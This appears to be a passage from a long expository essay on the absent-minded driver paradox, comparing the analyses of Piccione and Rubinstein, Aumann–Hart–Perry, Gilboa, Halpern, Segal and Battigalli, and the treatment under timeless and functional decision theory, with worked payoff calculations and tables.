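A defender of 0.53 can say that the notebook average is the right payoff to expect, given that one is at an intersection. But the driver receives one payoff per trip, and both revised calculations lead to a lower average payoff per trip than the plan he made in the bar.

| Probability of continuing | How the driver arrives at it | Expected payoff per trip | Total over 900 trips | Average over intersections visited |
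|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | Plan made in the bar | 4/3 (1.33) | 1,200 | 1.60 |
| 0.53 | α recalculated for each p | 1.28 | 1,148 | 1.67 |
| 4/9 | α fixed, plan that survives review | 32/27 (1.19) | 1,067 | 1.64 |
| 1/3 | α fixed at 3/5, one revision | 1 | 900 | 1.50 |

The expected payoff can be written as U(p) = 4/3 − 3(p − 2/3)², so any departure from 2/3 lowers it by three times the square of the difference. The 0.53 plan loses about 0.06 per trip, the 4/9 plan about 0.15, and the 1/3 plan about 0.33.

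A driver can also lose money without changing how he drives. Schwarz points out that if a coin is worth more to the driver on the road than in the bar, someone can profit by buying it from him before the trip and selling it back to him on the road. Without a coin, the driver's best plan is worth 1 in the bar and also 1 on the road, by the notebook average. A fair coin raises these values to 5/4 in the bar and 5/3 on the road. He should be willing to sell the coin for a little over 1/4 and buy it back at the first intersection for a little under 2/3. He then has the same coin and about 0.4 less money.

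## Choosing only the present action: the Aumann–Hart–Perry reply

In both revised calculations, the driver's choice of p at one intersection determines more than the toss he is about to make. Aumann, Hart and Perry reject this and hold that he is at one intersection and chooses only what to do there.

Aumann, Hart and Perry's reply has two premises, which Piccione and Rubinstein quote. At one intersection the driver "can determine the action only there, and not at the other intersection". He also knows that "whatever reasoning obtains at one must obtain also at the other". So he can't choose his behaviour at the other intersection, but he can predict it from his reasoning at this one.

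To use both premises, the driver supposes that he continues with some probability q at the other intersection and works out the best probability p of continuing at this one. He rejects any q that would lead him to a different p, because he reasons the same way at both intersections and so must reach the same answer. A remaining value is action-optimal, meaning that if he uses it at the other intersection, he has no reason to use a different one here.

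### The value of a single toss

By the share of visits, a driver who continues with probability q has α = 1/(1 + q). If he is at the first, he gets nothing unless he continues now, and continuing takes him to the second, where his prospects are worth 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q. Being at the first is therefore worth p(4 − 3q). If he is at the second, the present toss decides everything, and he can expect 4 − 3p. Weighting the two figures by his belief gives

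[p(4 − 3q) + q(4 − 3p)]/(1 + q) = (4p − 6pq + 4q)/(1 + q).

For a given q, this is a straight line in p. It has no p² term because the present toss happens only once. Its slope is

(4 − 6q)/(1 + q).

If q is below 2/3, the slope is positive and he should continue for certain. If q is above 2/3, he should exit for certain. Neither choice matches the q he assumed. At q = 2/3 the slope is zero, so every p is equally good, including 2/3. Therefore 2/3 is the only action-optimal value, and it is also the plan he made in the bar.

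The numerator, 4 − 6q, is the slope at p = q of U, the trip's expected payoff. At the first intersection, a small increase in his chance of continuing gains him 4 − 3q per unit of increase. At the second it loses him 3 per unit, and he is there q times as often, so the net gain is proportional to 4 − 3q − 3q. He weighed the same gain and loss in the bar when he looked for the maximum of U. Aumann and colleagues call it "a general phenomenon" that the planning-optimal decision is also action-optimal.

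The other answers come from small changes to the same expression. If the driver sets q equal to p before maximising, he gets (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which peaks at p ≈ 0.53. If he uses q only for his belief about where he is, and applies p to the later toss as well, the result is Piccione and Rubinstein's formula, which leads to 4/9. Aumann and colleagues get 2/3 because they maximise over p with q fixed and only then require p to equal q.

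LessWrong's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* presents this as an analysis under causal decision theory. The description fits because the formula counts only what the present toss can cause, including the driver's arrival at the second intersection. The belief 1/(1 + q) makes him a thirder.

### Why he should use 2/3

Once the driver assumes q = 2/3, he expects 8/5 whatever he does now. If he exits this time instead of tossing his coin, he gets 0 instead of an expected 4/3 at the first intersection, or 4 instead of an expected 2 at the second. He gives these cases probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5, so the weighted loss and gain are both 4/5 and cancel. If he continues for certain, a weighted gain of 2/5 at the first intersection cancels a weighted loss of 2/5 at the second.

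It is then hard to see why the driver should randomize, continuing with probability 2/3. A discussion on LessWrong raises this difficulty and compares him to the man in Death in Damascus, a standard problem for causal decision theory. Death, who is very good at predicting where people will be, tells the man that they will meet tomorrow. If the man expects to stay in Damascus, he has reason to flee to Aleppo, and if he expects to flee, he has reason to stay. One proposal is that he should randomize with the probabilities that would make staying and fleeing look equally good to someone using them. Game theorists are used to players randomizing between equally good options. In matching pennies, a player whose opponent plays heads half the time does equally well with heads or tails, yet in the only equilibrium both players toss fair coins.

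The second premise supplies part of an answer. If the driver decides to exit because all choices are equal, he must expect to reason the same way at the other intersection, which makes q equal to 0. But then he knows that he is at the first intersection and believes that he would exit at the second, so continuing now is worth 4 and exiting is worth 0. The choices were equal only on the assumption that q was 2/3. Any other fixed value of q would likewise give him a reason to deviate from it.

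That argument rules out the alternatives as habits, but it gives him no reason to toss the coin on this particular visit. This gap is serious if action-optimality is supposed to guide a driver who has no plan, but it matters less if he already has a plan and wants to know whether reaching an intersection gives him a reason to abandon it. His plan is then to use 2/3, and the calculation gives him no reason to change it.

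A driver without a coin can't be reassured in this way. He must take the same definite action at both intersections, so q is 1 or 0. If he assumes that he always continues, exiting is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. If he assumes that he always exits, continuing is worth 4 and exiting is worth 0. Neither action is action-optimal, although always continuing is still the best plan from the bar. The general agreement between planning and action therefore fails when the driver can't randomise. This is probably the weakest point of the reply, since it is hard to see why the driver's present act should be rational only if he has a suitable coin.

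### Two agents in place of one driver

The plan has an expected payoff of 4/3 when the driver is in the bar and 8/5 when he is at an intersection. Aumann, Hart and Perry judge consistency by whether the recommended action changes, not by whether the expected payoff does. Itzhak Gilboa's two-player version of the trip, in which each player is equally likely to act first, shows why the expected payoff is higher at the intersection.

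Suppose that one player continues with probability p and the other with probability q, and both receive the payoff of the trip. Before anyone has acted, the first of these players expects

½ · p(4 − 3q) + ½ · q(4 − 3p) = ½(4p − 6pq + 4q).

His turn comes with probability (1 + q)/2. If it never comes, the other player has already left at the first exit and the payoff is 0. His expected payoff when his turn comes is therefore the overall expected payoff divided by the probability of getting a turn, which is exactly the formula of Aumann and colleagues. With both probabilities at 2/3, he has a 5/6 chance of a turn and expects 8/5 if he gets one. The overall expected payoff is 5/6 of 8/5, or 4/3, as it would be in any problem with ordinary information. Getting a turn raises his expected payoff because it rules out a trip that ended before he could act.

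The driver himself gets no such news, since he reaches an intersection on every trip. For him, 8/5 is an average over visits, in which longer trips count more than once. Averaging this way led him to the wrong choice earlier because his choice of p changed the number of visits he was averaging over. Here he holds q fixed while he compares values of p, so he divides the value of every option by the same number, 1 + q, which doesn't change which option is best.

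Gilboa goes further, arguing in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* that the standard theory already implicitly requires such a reformulation and that the paradox comes from modelling the trip in a way that violates this requirement. He also drops the planning stage. His model has only two agents, each taking the other's behaviour as given, and in its only symmetric equilibrium both continue with probability 2/3.

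Piccione and Rubinstein reply that describing the driver as separate agents excludes by definition the case they wanted to examine, in which a driver controls what he does at a later intersection. This objection counts against Gilboa's claim that his formulation is the correct one, but counts less against using his game to check a calculation. Besides its symmetric equilibrium, the game has one in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Aumann and colleagues rule this out with their second premise, since a single driver can't reason differently at two places he can't tell apart. Gilboa needs a further reason to choose the symmetric equilibrium.

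### Three exits

For the original road, the two premises leave one answer. Aumann and colleagues also give an example for which they leave several. The road now has three indistinguishable intersections. Exiting at the first pays 7, exiting at the second pays 0, exiting at the third pays 22, and driving past all three pays 2. The expected payoff from the start is

U(p) = 7(1 − p) + 22p²(1 − p) + 2p³ = 7 − 7p + 22p² − 20p³.

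Always exiting gives a payoff of 7, more than any other plan. The expected payoff falls from 7 at p = 0 to about 6.31 at p = 7/30, rises to 6.5 at p = 1/2, and then falls to 2 at p = 1.

On the road, a driver who continues with probability q at the other intersections visits the three intersections in the proportions 1 : q : q². His prospects at the first are 7(1 − p) + pq(22 − 20q), since he reaches the third only if he continues now and again at the second. At the second they are p(22 − 20q), and at the third they are 22 − 20p. The weighted average is

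[7 + 22q² + p(−7 + 44q − 60q²)]/(1 + q + q²).

This is again linear in p, and its slope has the same sign as −7 + 44q − 60q² = (30q − 7)(1 − 2q). At q = 0 the slope is negative, so a driver who always exits should exit now, because continuing would take him to the second intersection, where he would exit with a payoff of 0. At q = 7/30 and q = 1/2 the slope is zero, so every p is equally good. All three values of q are therefore action-optimal.

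| Probability of continuing | Expected payoff from the start | Expected payoff at an intersection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 7/30 | 6.31 | 6.37 |
| 1/2 | 6.5 | 50/7 (7.14) |

The middle row shows how weak the test is. At 7/30 the planning curve is at a local minimum, so any small change of plan in the bar would have been an improvement. The driver at an intersection can't see this, because he judges one toss at a time and changing a single toss makes no difference to his expected payoff. The value 7/30 is also unstable. If q were slightly higher, he would want to continue for certain, and if it were slightly lower, he would want to exit for certain. At 1/2 he would instead have reason to exit if q were slightly higher and to continue if it were slightly lower.

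The bottom row is a bigger problem. In the bar, always exiting has an expected payoff of 7, and tossing a fair coin has 6.5. On the road, the fair coin's expected payoff is 50/7, which is more than 7. Both rules pass the test, and the driver seems to have a reason to prefer the fair coin even though it is the worse rule.

### Coordinating on a rule

Aumann and colleagues answer that the driver can't switch to 1/2 at one intersection unless he also switches at the others, which takes coordination. Because he is absent-minded, "coordination can take place only before he starts out", in the bar. There he compares the plans by U(p) and chooses to exit.

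dadadarren finds this unconvincing. He compares the case to a game with several equilibria, where, on the standard view, no single player can choose which one they will all play, and custom or some other outside influence settles it. But even separate people in such a game may well settle on the equilibrium that pays them all most, and the driver is only one person. By the payoff he calculates on the road, that equilibrium is 1/2. dadadarren considers the appeal to absentmindedness ad hoc. He adds that if the planning-optimal value is always action-optimal and the driver always chooses it, then the payoff calculated on the road never affects the decision.

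The forum user JBlack agreed with him that coordination isn't the obstacle, since a driver who reasons the same way everywhere can easily coordinate with himself. The trouble is that 50/7 is the wrong thing to coordinate on. Anyone who is persuaded by that figure will be persuaded at the first intersection, where he knows that changing to 1/2 is a mistake. dadadarren answered that the driver need not have changed from another rule, because he could skip the planning in the bar and arrive at 1/2 by doing all his thinking at an intersection.

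The expected payoff of 50/7 applies only to drivers who already use the fair coin. A driver whose rule is to exit knows, when he comes to an intersection, that it is the first. Switching to a fair coin for the rest of the trip would give him an expected payoff of 6.5, less than the 7 he gets by exiting. On 800 trips, drivers who use the coin exit 400 times at the first intersection, 200 times at the second and 100 times at the third, and drive past all three 100 times, for a total payoff of 5,200. Drivers who always exit get 5,600. The coin's average per visit is higher than 7 because it counts each trip with a payoff of 22 three times, once for each intersection visited, and each trip with a payoff of 7 only once.

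A driver who has been using the coin, on the other hand, can't gain on the present trip by deciding to exit. Exiting now is worth (4/7)(7) + (2/7)(0) + (1/7)(22), which is 50/7 again. He would have gained only if his rule had been to exit from the start of the trip. So neither kind of driver has a reason to change on the road, which is why both rules are action-optimal.

JBlack also offered a version without any uncertainty about one's own position. A random draw assigns three people who reason identically to the three intersections, one to each, and all three receive the payoff of the trip. If each decides by a fair coin, the car has a 7/12 chance of reaching any given person. The average payoff is 50/7 for those it reaches and 5.6 for those it doesn't, which gives an overall average of 6.5. Before the draw, all three would agree to exit, and the possibility that the car has already reached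 them gives them no reason to prefer another rule.

This settles which rule earns more, but dadadarren's complaint still partly holds. If a driver starts thinking only at an intersection, the two premises leave him with three values and no way to choose between them. To choose, he has to calculate U(p), which makes the other calculation unnecessary. Aumann and colleagues can accept this if their aim was to show that a driver on the road has no reason to abandon the best plan. But their method is incomplete as an account of how to decide on the road.

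Later work on games also uses stable strategies, even though they may not be the best ones. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) turns to them because the best strategy can be very hard to compute or even to approximate. Its equilibrium concept rests on the first premise of Aumann and colleagues, that a player at one information set cannot influence what she does at others. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) gives an example in which a player chooses between left and right at two points. Going right both times is best, with a payoff of 2, but going left both times is also stable, because a player who expects to go left later does best by going left now. Since one can raise the payoff of 2 without limit while left remains stable, a stable strategy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025), however, the absentminded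 party's best plan in advance is also her best strategy at any information set.

### Replanning once, and valuing what comes next

Other writers tried to recover the plan without limiting the driver to a single toss. Joseph Halpern's *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees* lets the driver revise his whole plan, but only when he first reaches the information set, so α is 1 and the entire trip lies ahead. He then faces the same calculation as in the bar, whatever the payoffs. He continues with probability 2/3 if he has a coin and for certain if he doesn't, and on the road with three exits he exits.

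Halpern identified a class of problems, which he called problems of partial recall, in which a plan is optimal exactly when an agent who reviews it in this way would keep it. His approach handles the case that Aumann and colleagues' approach cannot, but it depends on the belief that a driver who reviews his plan must be at the first intersection, which Piccione and Rubinstein disputed.

In the second half of his paper, Halpern considers whether the decision-maker knows which strategy he is following, which game trees leave out. Suppose the driver changes his plan at the first intersection and remembers the change. When he reaches the second, he can work out that he has already passed an intersection, even though the tree puts both in the same information set. Halpern proposes a richer model with a language for describing such knowledge. Piccione and Rubinstein thought this was the only paper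 in the volume that tried to extend the model to cover it.

The economist Uzi Segal took a different approach. Segal (2000), in *Don't fool yourself to believe you won't fool yourself again*, proposes that the driver optimise with the payoff he will really end up with later on, instead of the one he ought to get. One can write the idea as an equation. Let W be the value that the driver places on being at an intersection. If he is at the first and continues, he will soon be at an intersection again, still unable to tell which, and will again value his position at W. So he enters W for that prospect, where the usual calculation enters 4 − 3p:

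W = α · pW + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

With α = 1/(1 + p), multiplying through by 1 + p gives W(1 + p) = pW + p(4 − 3p), and therefore

W = 4p − 3p².

This equals U(p), so the driver at an intersection values his trip as he did in the bar and prefers the same plan. The same steps on the road with three exits give 7 − 7p + 22p² − 20p³. The values at the intersection and in the bar agree because the equation counts each trip's payoff only once, at the visit where the trip ends. Every earlier visit contributes W, and these contributions cancel.

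So this recursion removes both the rise from 4/3 to 8/5 and the temptation to revise, and it works without a coin. But its use of W for the second intersection is doubtful. If the driver continues from the first intersection, he knows that he will reach the second and that his real expected payoff there will be 4 − 3p. W is the payoff he will expect once he has lost track of where he is. If he cares about where he spends the night, and not about how he will assess his position on the way, he has no obvious reason to use the mistaken estimate instead of the correct one.

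### What the driver controls

In their answer to the 1997 papers, Piccione and Rubinstein sort the replies by whether the driver makes a plan before the trip and whether, at an intersection, he can control his behaviour on later occasions. The economist Pierpaolo Battigalli took an intermediate position on control. His decision-maker chooses the present action and what he will do at any information set that the original plan would never have reached. The rationale is that he cannot tell a later self to depart from the plan when that self simply expects to carry it out. The driver has only one information set and always reaches it, so in his case Battigalli's rule is equivalent to that of Aumann and colleagues.

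| Position | Plan before the trip | What the driver settles at an intersection | With a coin | Without a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccione and Rubinstein's review | Yes | This toss and any later one | 4/9 | Nothing stable |
| Aumann and colleagues | Yes | This toss only | 2/3 | Nothing stable |
| Battigalli | Yes | This toss, and choices the plan would never reach | 2/3 | Nothing stable |
| Halpern | Yes | The whole plan, on first arrival only | 2/3 | Continue |
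| Gilboa | No | One agent's toss, with the other agent's given | 2/3 | Nothing stable that both agents share |

Piccione and Rubinstein doubted that limits on memory must also be limits on control. They imagine a field officer who can see the enemy but can't describe the position to the artillery officer, though he can still tell him to open fire. Similarly, a person might forget the details of a situation report and remember only what he decided to do. This is a fair reply to Battigalli, but it is harder to apply to the driver because, as Halpern's paper points out, a driver who remembered an order he gave himself at an intersection would know that he had passed one.

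The disagreement with Aumann and colleagues was partly about tone. They called Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis "unsound" in the abstract of a discussion paper and "questionable" in the published version, and they compared control over a later intersection to wizardry. But Piccione and Rubinstein had already set out the disputed method in their original paper. Economists often model a person whose tastes change over time as a series of separate selves, each taking the others' choices as given. Piccione and Rubinstein extended this multiself approach to imperfect recall and showed that the driver, once on the road, then has no reason to depart from the optimal strategy. In their reply, they agree that Aumann and colleagues' premises are possible and even plausible, and deny only that these are the sole way to understand the problem.

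Aumann and colleagues granted that one can imagine scenarios in which their premises fail, but said that nobody had yet described one that displays a paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein answered that it would be equally hard to produce the barber who shaves all and only those who don't shave themselves. If a scenario must rest on assumptions that already guarantee consistent behaviour, no scenario will display a paradox. The comparison suits the driver without a coin, whose reasoning goes round in a circle much as the barber's does. It fits the driver with a coin less well, because his case has a consistent solution at 2/3. The question for him is whether he must accept the premises that lead to that solution, and Piccione and Rubinstein thought he need not. They agreed with the economist Ken Binmore that the right way to proceed would remain mysterious until there were satisfactory models of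 the players as algorithms.

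## Choosing the output of one's own decision procedure: timeless and functional decision theory

Piccione and Rubinstein expected the right way to proceed to stay mysterious until someone could model the players as algorithms. Timeless decision theory (TDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) use a partial model of that kind. In both, the agent chooses the output of the computation by which he decides, which takes his beliefs and observations as input. The driver runs this computation at the first intersection and, if he continues, again at the second. He remembers nothing that could distinguish the two occasions, so the input is the same both times, and so is the output.

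### One output and two tosses

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the link with two calculators on opposite sides of the world, each adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows it too, although neither affects the other. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. A coincidental match is not subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down what the Paris calculator shows would have written a different number if it had shown one.

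FDT and causal decision theory (CDT) differ in whether the agent imagines changing a type or a token. The word "road" printed twice on a page is one type with two tokens. An agent who follows CDT imagines changing a token, the single act she is about to perform. An agent who follows FDT imagines changing the type, so every token changes with it. At an intersection, the CDT agent therefore considers using a different coin there while the coin at the other intersection stays the same, which is how Aumann and colleagues calculate, whereas the FDT agent considers using a different coin at both.

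One forum contributor compared CDT to advice for a time traveller who has just leapt into your body, shares your preferences, and can change only one toss. The contributor compared TDT to advice for a god who can control what your reasoning concludes, and so can change the rule behind both tosses.

Suppose the driver expects to continue with probability 2/3 and wonders whether to exit for certain instead. By Aumann and colleagues' calculation, exiting and randomizing are both worth 8/5, so he has no reason to randomize on this visit. If he is choosing an output for both intersections, he does have a reason, because exiting for certain would mean leaving at the first exit and getting 0, whereas continuing with probability 2/3 at each intersection is worth 4/3.

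The two runs share the probability p, but the coin can land differently in each. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on FDT, treats separate implementations of one function as having identical results, so the driver's expected payoff depends on what counts as the result. If the result were the word "continue" or "exit", he would do the same thing at both intersections. He would reach the motel with probability p, take the first exit with probability 1 − p, and never get home. His expected payoff would be p, which is at most 1, the payoff from always continuing.

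The output of the driver's decision procedure has to be an instruction, such as "continue with probability 2/3". He follows the same instruction at each intersection but randomizes separately each time, so he may continue at the first and exit at the second, which takes him home. If the instruction is to continue with probability p, this happens with probability p(1 − p).

If the driver used a computer program that generates pseudo-random numbers from the same starting value each time, he would get the same number at both intersections. A program that moves on to a new number after each use keeps a trace of the earlier visit, which some forum contributors described as a limited kind of memory. A physical source of chance, such as radioactive decay, gives independent results without storing anything.

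### What a timeless driver does with his observation

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) adds nodes for the outputs of computations to causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The agent's own decision is one of these outputs. The agent then takes into account the correlations that arise because two things run the same computation.

Other correlations don't affect how a timeless agent compares his options. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of people who don't. A gene causes both the abscesses and the taste for gum, and chewing protects people whether or not they have the gene. Among carriers, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among non-carriers, the figures are 8% and 11%. A timeless agent chews gum, because the gene doesn't carry out his reasoning and his decision doesn't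 determine whether he has it.

The driver's two choices come from the same computation, so a driver who follows TDT treats them as linked. His observation is harder to handle. A TDT agent conditions on what he observes and then imagines setting his output. This causes no trouble in Newcomb's problem with a closed box, because nothing the agent sees depends on whether he will take one box or two. But the driver's position depends on his output, since he can be at the second intersection only if the same computation produced "continue" at the first. There are three ways to carry out the procedure, and they give three answers.

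The driver may treat "I am at an intersection" as something he already knew, since every trip reaches one. His expected payoff from setting his output to p is then 4p − 3p², and he chooses 2/3. One forum contributor took this view, arguing that the driver shouldn't recalculate his probabilities when he has no new information. Another replied that he does learn something, because what he sees distinguishes an intersection from the rest of the road. That is true, but he learns about the present moment, not about which trip he is on, so the information can affect his choice only if he assigns probabilities to moments as well as to whole trips.

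A thirder does assign such probabilities, and he may let them vary with the output he is considering. Setting the output to p changes what he did at the first intersection, and with it the chance that he has already passed it. He then maximises (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p) and continues with probability 0.53. This seems the most natural way for a thirder to apply TDT, because in Newcomb's problem TDT also lets a past event, the prediction, vary with the agent's choice.

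The remaining possibility is to calculate α from the rule he believes he has followed and hold it fixed, while the new output governs this toss and any later one. The only stable answer is then 4/9. This fits TDT badly, because the driver treats his output as determining what the computation does at the next intersection but not what it did at the last one, although the same computation runs at both.

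| How the timeless driver treats his observation | With a coin | Payoff per trip | Without a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| It changes no probability | 2/3 | 1.33 | Continue |
| α follows p | 0.53 | 1.28 | Continue |
| α stays fixed while p varies | 4/9 | 1.19 | Nothing stable |

Letting α depend on p also solves the case where the driver cannot randomize. Always continuing is then worth (8 − 6)/2 = 1 and always exiting is worth 0, so the timeless driver continues, as he planned in the bar.

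A forum contributor called letting α follow p a "cool trick" that gives the correct answer "mostly", even after updating. The loss on the original road is small, at 0.06 per trip. On Aumann and colleagues' road with three exits, where always exiting pays 7, the loss is larger. The average payoff over visits there is

(7 − 7p + 66p² − 60p³)/(1 + p + p²),

which peaks at about 7.14, near p = 0.495. A timeless driver who used this formula would toss an almost fair coin and average about 6.5 per trip.

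A halfer who let α follow p would still get 2/3 in the original case. The driver's answer therefore depends on how he forms beliefs about his position, which is a separate question from whether he should choose an act or an output.

### Wei Dai's question

Wei Dai introduced the problem to LessWrong in a 2009 post, asking why professional decision theorists had missed "TDT/UDT", the solution on which the forum had more or less converged. In the comments, pengvado derived p = 0.53 by letting α vary with p. He said that this calculation was right for bets offered separately at each intersection, but that the driver shouldn't maximise the quantity it gives, because it counts some trips twice. Yudkowsky was delighted and wrote that he hadn't expected readers to solve the problem in the comments.

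Wei Dai didn't think they had solved the problem. He wanted a general decision algorithm that makes the right choices and, if possible, also makes sense as an account of the agent's beliefs. He wrote that finding the errors in Piccione and Rubinstein's reasoning was not the real problem. Updateless decision theory (UDT) made the right choice here without using the probability of being at the first intersection, which he found unsatisfying. He asked whether TDT gave the right answer and, if so, how. He couldn't find out for himself because nobody had specified TDT formally enough for him to apply it mechanically.

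The complaint seems justified, because someone who knows only that a timeless agent conditions on his observations and then sets his output could reach any of the three answers.

Elsewhere in the discussion, a reader asked how adding randomness could improve an algorithm. Yudkowsky called this a very special case. He wrote that a simple deterministic algorithm would do better if the driver could remember his past actions, but that without that memory all the remaining deterministic algorithms are "stupid". In 2016 he added a note to his first comment, in which he wrote that Wei Dai was correct and that he himself had been meeting the problem for the first time and had misunderstood the point. The note contains no calculation for TDT.

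### The formula for functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares give an explicit formula for functional decision theory alongside formulas for evidential decision theory (EDT) and CDT. In each, the agent picks the action a with the highest expected value of the payoff V. P stands for his beliefs, x for what he has observed and G for a diagram of what depends on what.

- EDT: the a that maximises E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)
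- CDT: the a that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- FDT: the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The vertical bar means "given". The operator do, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that the agent sets a variable directly and recalculates only the variables downstream of it. In the last formula, FDT(P, G, x) is a variable in the agent's model of the world that represents the output of his decision procedure for the input x.

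An agent who uses either of the first two formulas conditions on OBS = x. In the FDT formula, x appears only in the name of the variable that the agent sets. So if an agent observes y instead of x, under CDT she conditions on y, while under FDT she intervenes on a different variable, FDT(P, G, y), and does not change her beliefs P.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large box only if she predicts that the agent will leave the small one behind on seeing both full. An agent who follows FDT therefore leaves the $1,000 in the small box, even though she can see the million in the large one.

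Applied to the driver, the terms of the formula stand for the following:

| Term | In the driver's problem |
|---|---|
| x | "I am at an intersection", the only observation he can make |
| a | A coin that tells him to continue with probability p |
| P | The beliefs he had in the bar, including that the tosses are independent |
| G | Arrows from FDT(P, G, x) to his choice at each intersection, and from those choices to where he ends up |
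| do(FDT(P, G, x) = p) | He supposes that he uses the coin p at every intersection he reaches |
| E(V given that supposition) | 0·(1 − p) + 4·p(1 − p) + 1·p² = 4p − 3p² |

The value is highest at p = 2/3. Yudkowsky and Soares assume a finite set of actions, so the driver must choose from a finite set of coins, but p = 2/3 is still the best choice if the set includes that coin.

The diagram also shows why he doesn't need α. It has a node for his choice at each intersection, but the CDT formula has only one ACT. A causal decision theorist therefore has to ask which node is the act he is now performing, and α expresses his uncertainty about that. A functional decision theorist sets a variable upstream of both nodes, so he can do the calculation without knowing where he is.

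The second premise of Aumann and colleagues, that whatever reasoning obtains at one intersection must obtain at the other, contains the idea of a shared function. They apply it after maximising, to reject any answer that the driver wouldn't give at both intersections. The functional decision theorist applies it earlier, varying both choices together as he compares the options. On its own, that change would move a thirder's answer from 2/3 to 0.53. The functional decision theorist still gets 2/3 because he also stops weighting the payoffs by the probability of being at each intersection.

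Unlike the driver in Aumann and colleagues' analysis, he has an answer even when he has no coin to toss. He compares 1 for continuing with 0 for exiting, and continues. On the road with three exits, he compares the expected payoff of every p and always exits, so he does not need an earlier plan to choose among several stable values. Yudkowsky and Soares claim more generally that agents who follow FDT act as they would ideally have committed themselves to act, without needing a binding commitment.

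### Acts and policies within the theory

The formula selects an output for one input at a time, although Yudkowsky and Soares would rather compare policies. They write that the difference matters in some multi-agent problems. It can't matter for the original driver, whose whole policy is a value of p.

A driver with two kinds of observation can do worse by choosing one output at a time than by comparing whole policies, even though he is alone. On Piccione and Rubinstein's longer road, which ends in a choice that the driver recognises, the best plan is to continue twice and turn left, for a payoff of 1. Continuing once, exiting and then turning right gives a payoff of 3. If he chooses one output at a time and expects to turn right at the end, continuing with probability p gives him an expected payoff of 3p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, where it is 3/4. When he reaches the last choice,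 left would be worth 1/4 and right 3/4, so he does turn right. Given either output, he has no reason to change the other, but the combination is worse than the best plan. He is sure to find the best plan only if he compares whole policies.

LessWrong's entry *absentminded driver*, which comes from the explanatory website Arbital, attributes the answer 2/3 to "the updateless form of timeless decision theory". It argues that "logical decision theorists", who include followers of TDT and FDT, get 2/3 by the same steps that anyone would use before the trip. They would find it strange if the reasonable answer differed from the best policy or required a different calculation.

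The entry attributes the answer 4/9 to a driver who, not being a logical decision theorist, thinks he can change his policy without affecting the chance that he is already at the second intersection. The word "updateless" is essential here because a thirder who gives up that belief but still updates only reaches 0.53.

### Supposing a different output

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. His main technical objection is to supposing that a function returns something it doesn't. If the driver's procedure returns 2/3, it does so as a matter of mathematics, and "it returns 1/2" is as false as a wrong sum. Mathematicians who assume something false in order to refute it accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If the driver reasoned that way, he could derive any payoff from the supposition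 that his procedure returns 1/2. Schwarz adds that there are no good models for supposing impossible things, and that the resulting beliefs may not obey the laws of probability.

The theory's developers concede that they have no general method for working out what would change if a decision procedure gave a different output, but they consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They argue that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures that may turn out to be false, and that an agent needs to know only how the things that track his decision would change.

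In the driver's case, it is easy to say what would follow from a different output. If the output were 1/2, he would use a fair coin at both intersections, and the rest of the story would stay the same. He can also avoid the impossible supposition by following Schwarz's suggestion to suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem", which could be true. The driver would then suppose that he is the kind of person who continues with probability p, and from the bar his expected payoff is again 4p − 3p². At an intersection, however, a thirder could make the same supposition, condition on being there, and get an optimal p of about 0.53. Schwarz's proposal therefore doesn't settle whether the driver should update.

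Schwarz also objects that the supposition is too broad, since it covers what everyone who follows FDT does in the same situation. He imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, but has reason to think that his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, so by FDT he should have children and be miserable. A commenter called James replied in 2022 that the father's choice can't have been the same, because the father's existence didn't depend on it in the way the son's does. Schwarz answered that he had only said the man has reason to believe it was the same. Neither point affects the driver's case, because the driver himself runs the computation both times, on the same night and with the same payoff at stake.

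The objection that Schwarz finds most intuitive is that FDT leads people to act for the sake of situations they know they aren't in. He argues that a man should pay a blackmailer $1 to avoid ruin, even if people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed, because not being blackmailed is no longer "on the table". The LessWrong user dxu replied that the man might be only a hypothetical version of himself, whose decision determines whether the threat ever happens. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real.

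The driver needs no such reply. Reaching an intersection doesn't rule out any of the three outcomes, so he isn't ignoring anything he knows about how the trip will end when he evaluates it as a whole. If he saw a sign reading "second exit", the blackmail objection would apply to him too, but he would no longer be absent-minded.

A later exchange in the comments on Schwarz's post concerns several copies of one decision procedure and, like the driver's case, has no predictor. A commenter, D, imagines an aircraft controlled by majority vote among three identical autopilots. Each can foresee that the other two will issue the same command, so its own command makes no difference unless a cosmic ray has disrupted one of them. Schwarz changed the example to three human pilots who reason from the same data and vote on whether to continue or divert. It seems obvious that they should vote to continue.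 But a pilot's vote decides the outcome only if the other two disagree, and their disagreement would suggest that something has gone wrong and that diverting is best. CDT therefore appears to tell all three to divert, which Schwarz, who defends CDT, called "perplexing" at first glance.

D also worried about FDT. The autopilots issue commands many times a second, and an autopilot that supposes a different output must suppose that it gave that output in the past as well, which would contradict its instruments' record of the flight so far. Schwarz saw no reason why such an aircraft should crash, since one can consider what would have happened under a supposition one knows to be false. But he found it crazy to choose by looking only at such cases. The driver's supposition also covers an earlier toss, but he has no record of that toss that it could contradict.

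## Choosing a policy without updating: updateless decision theory

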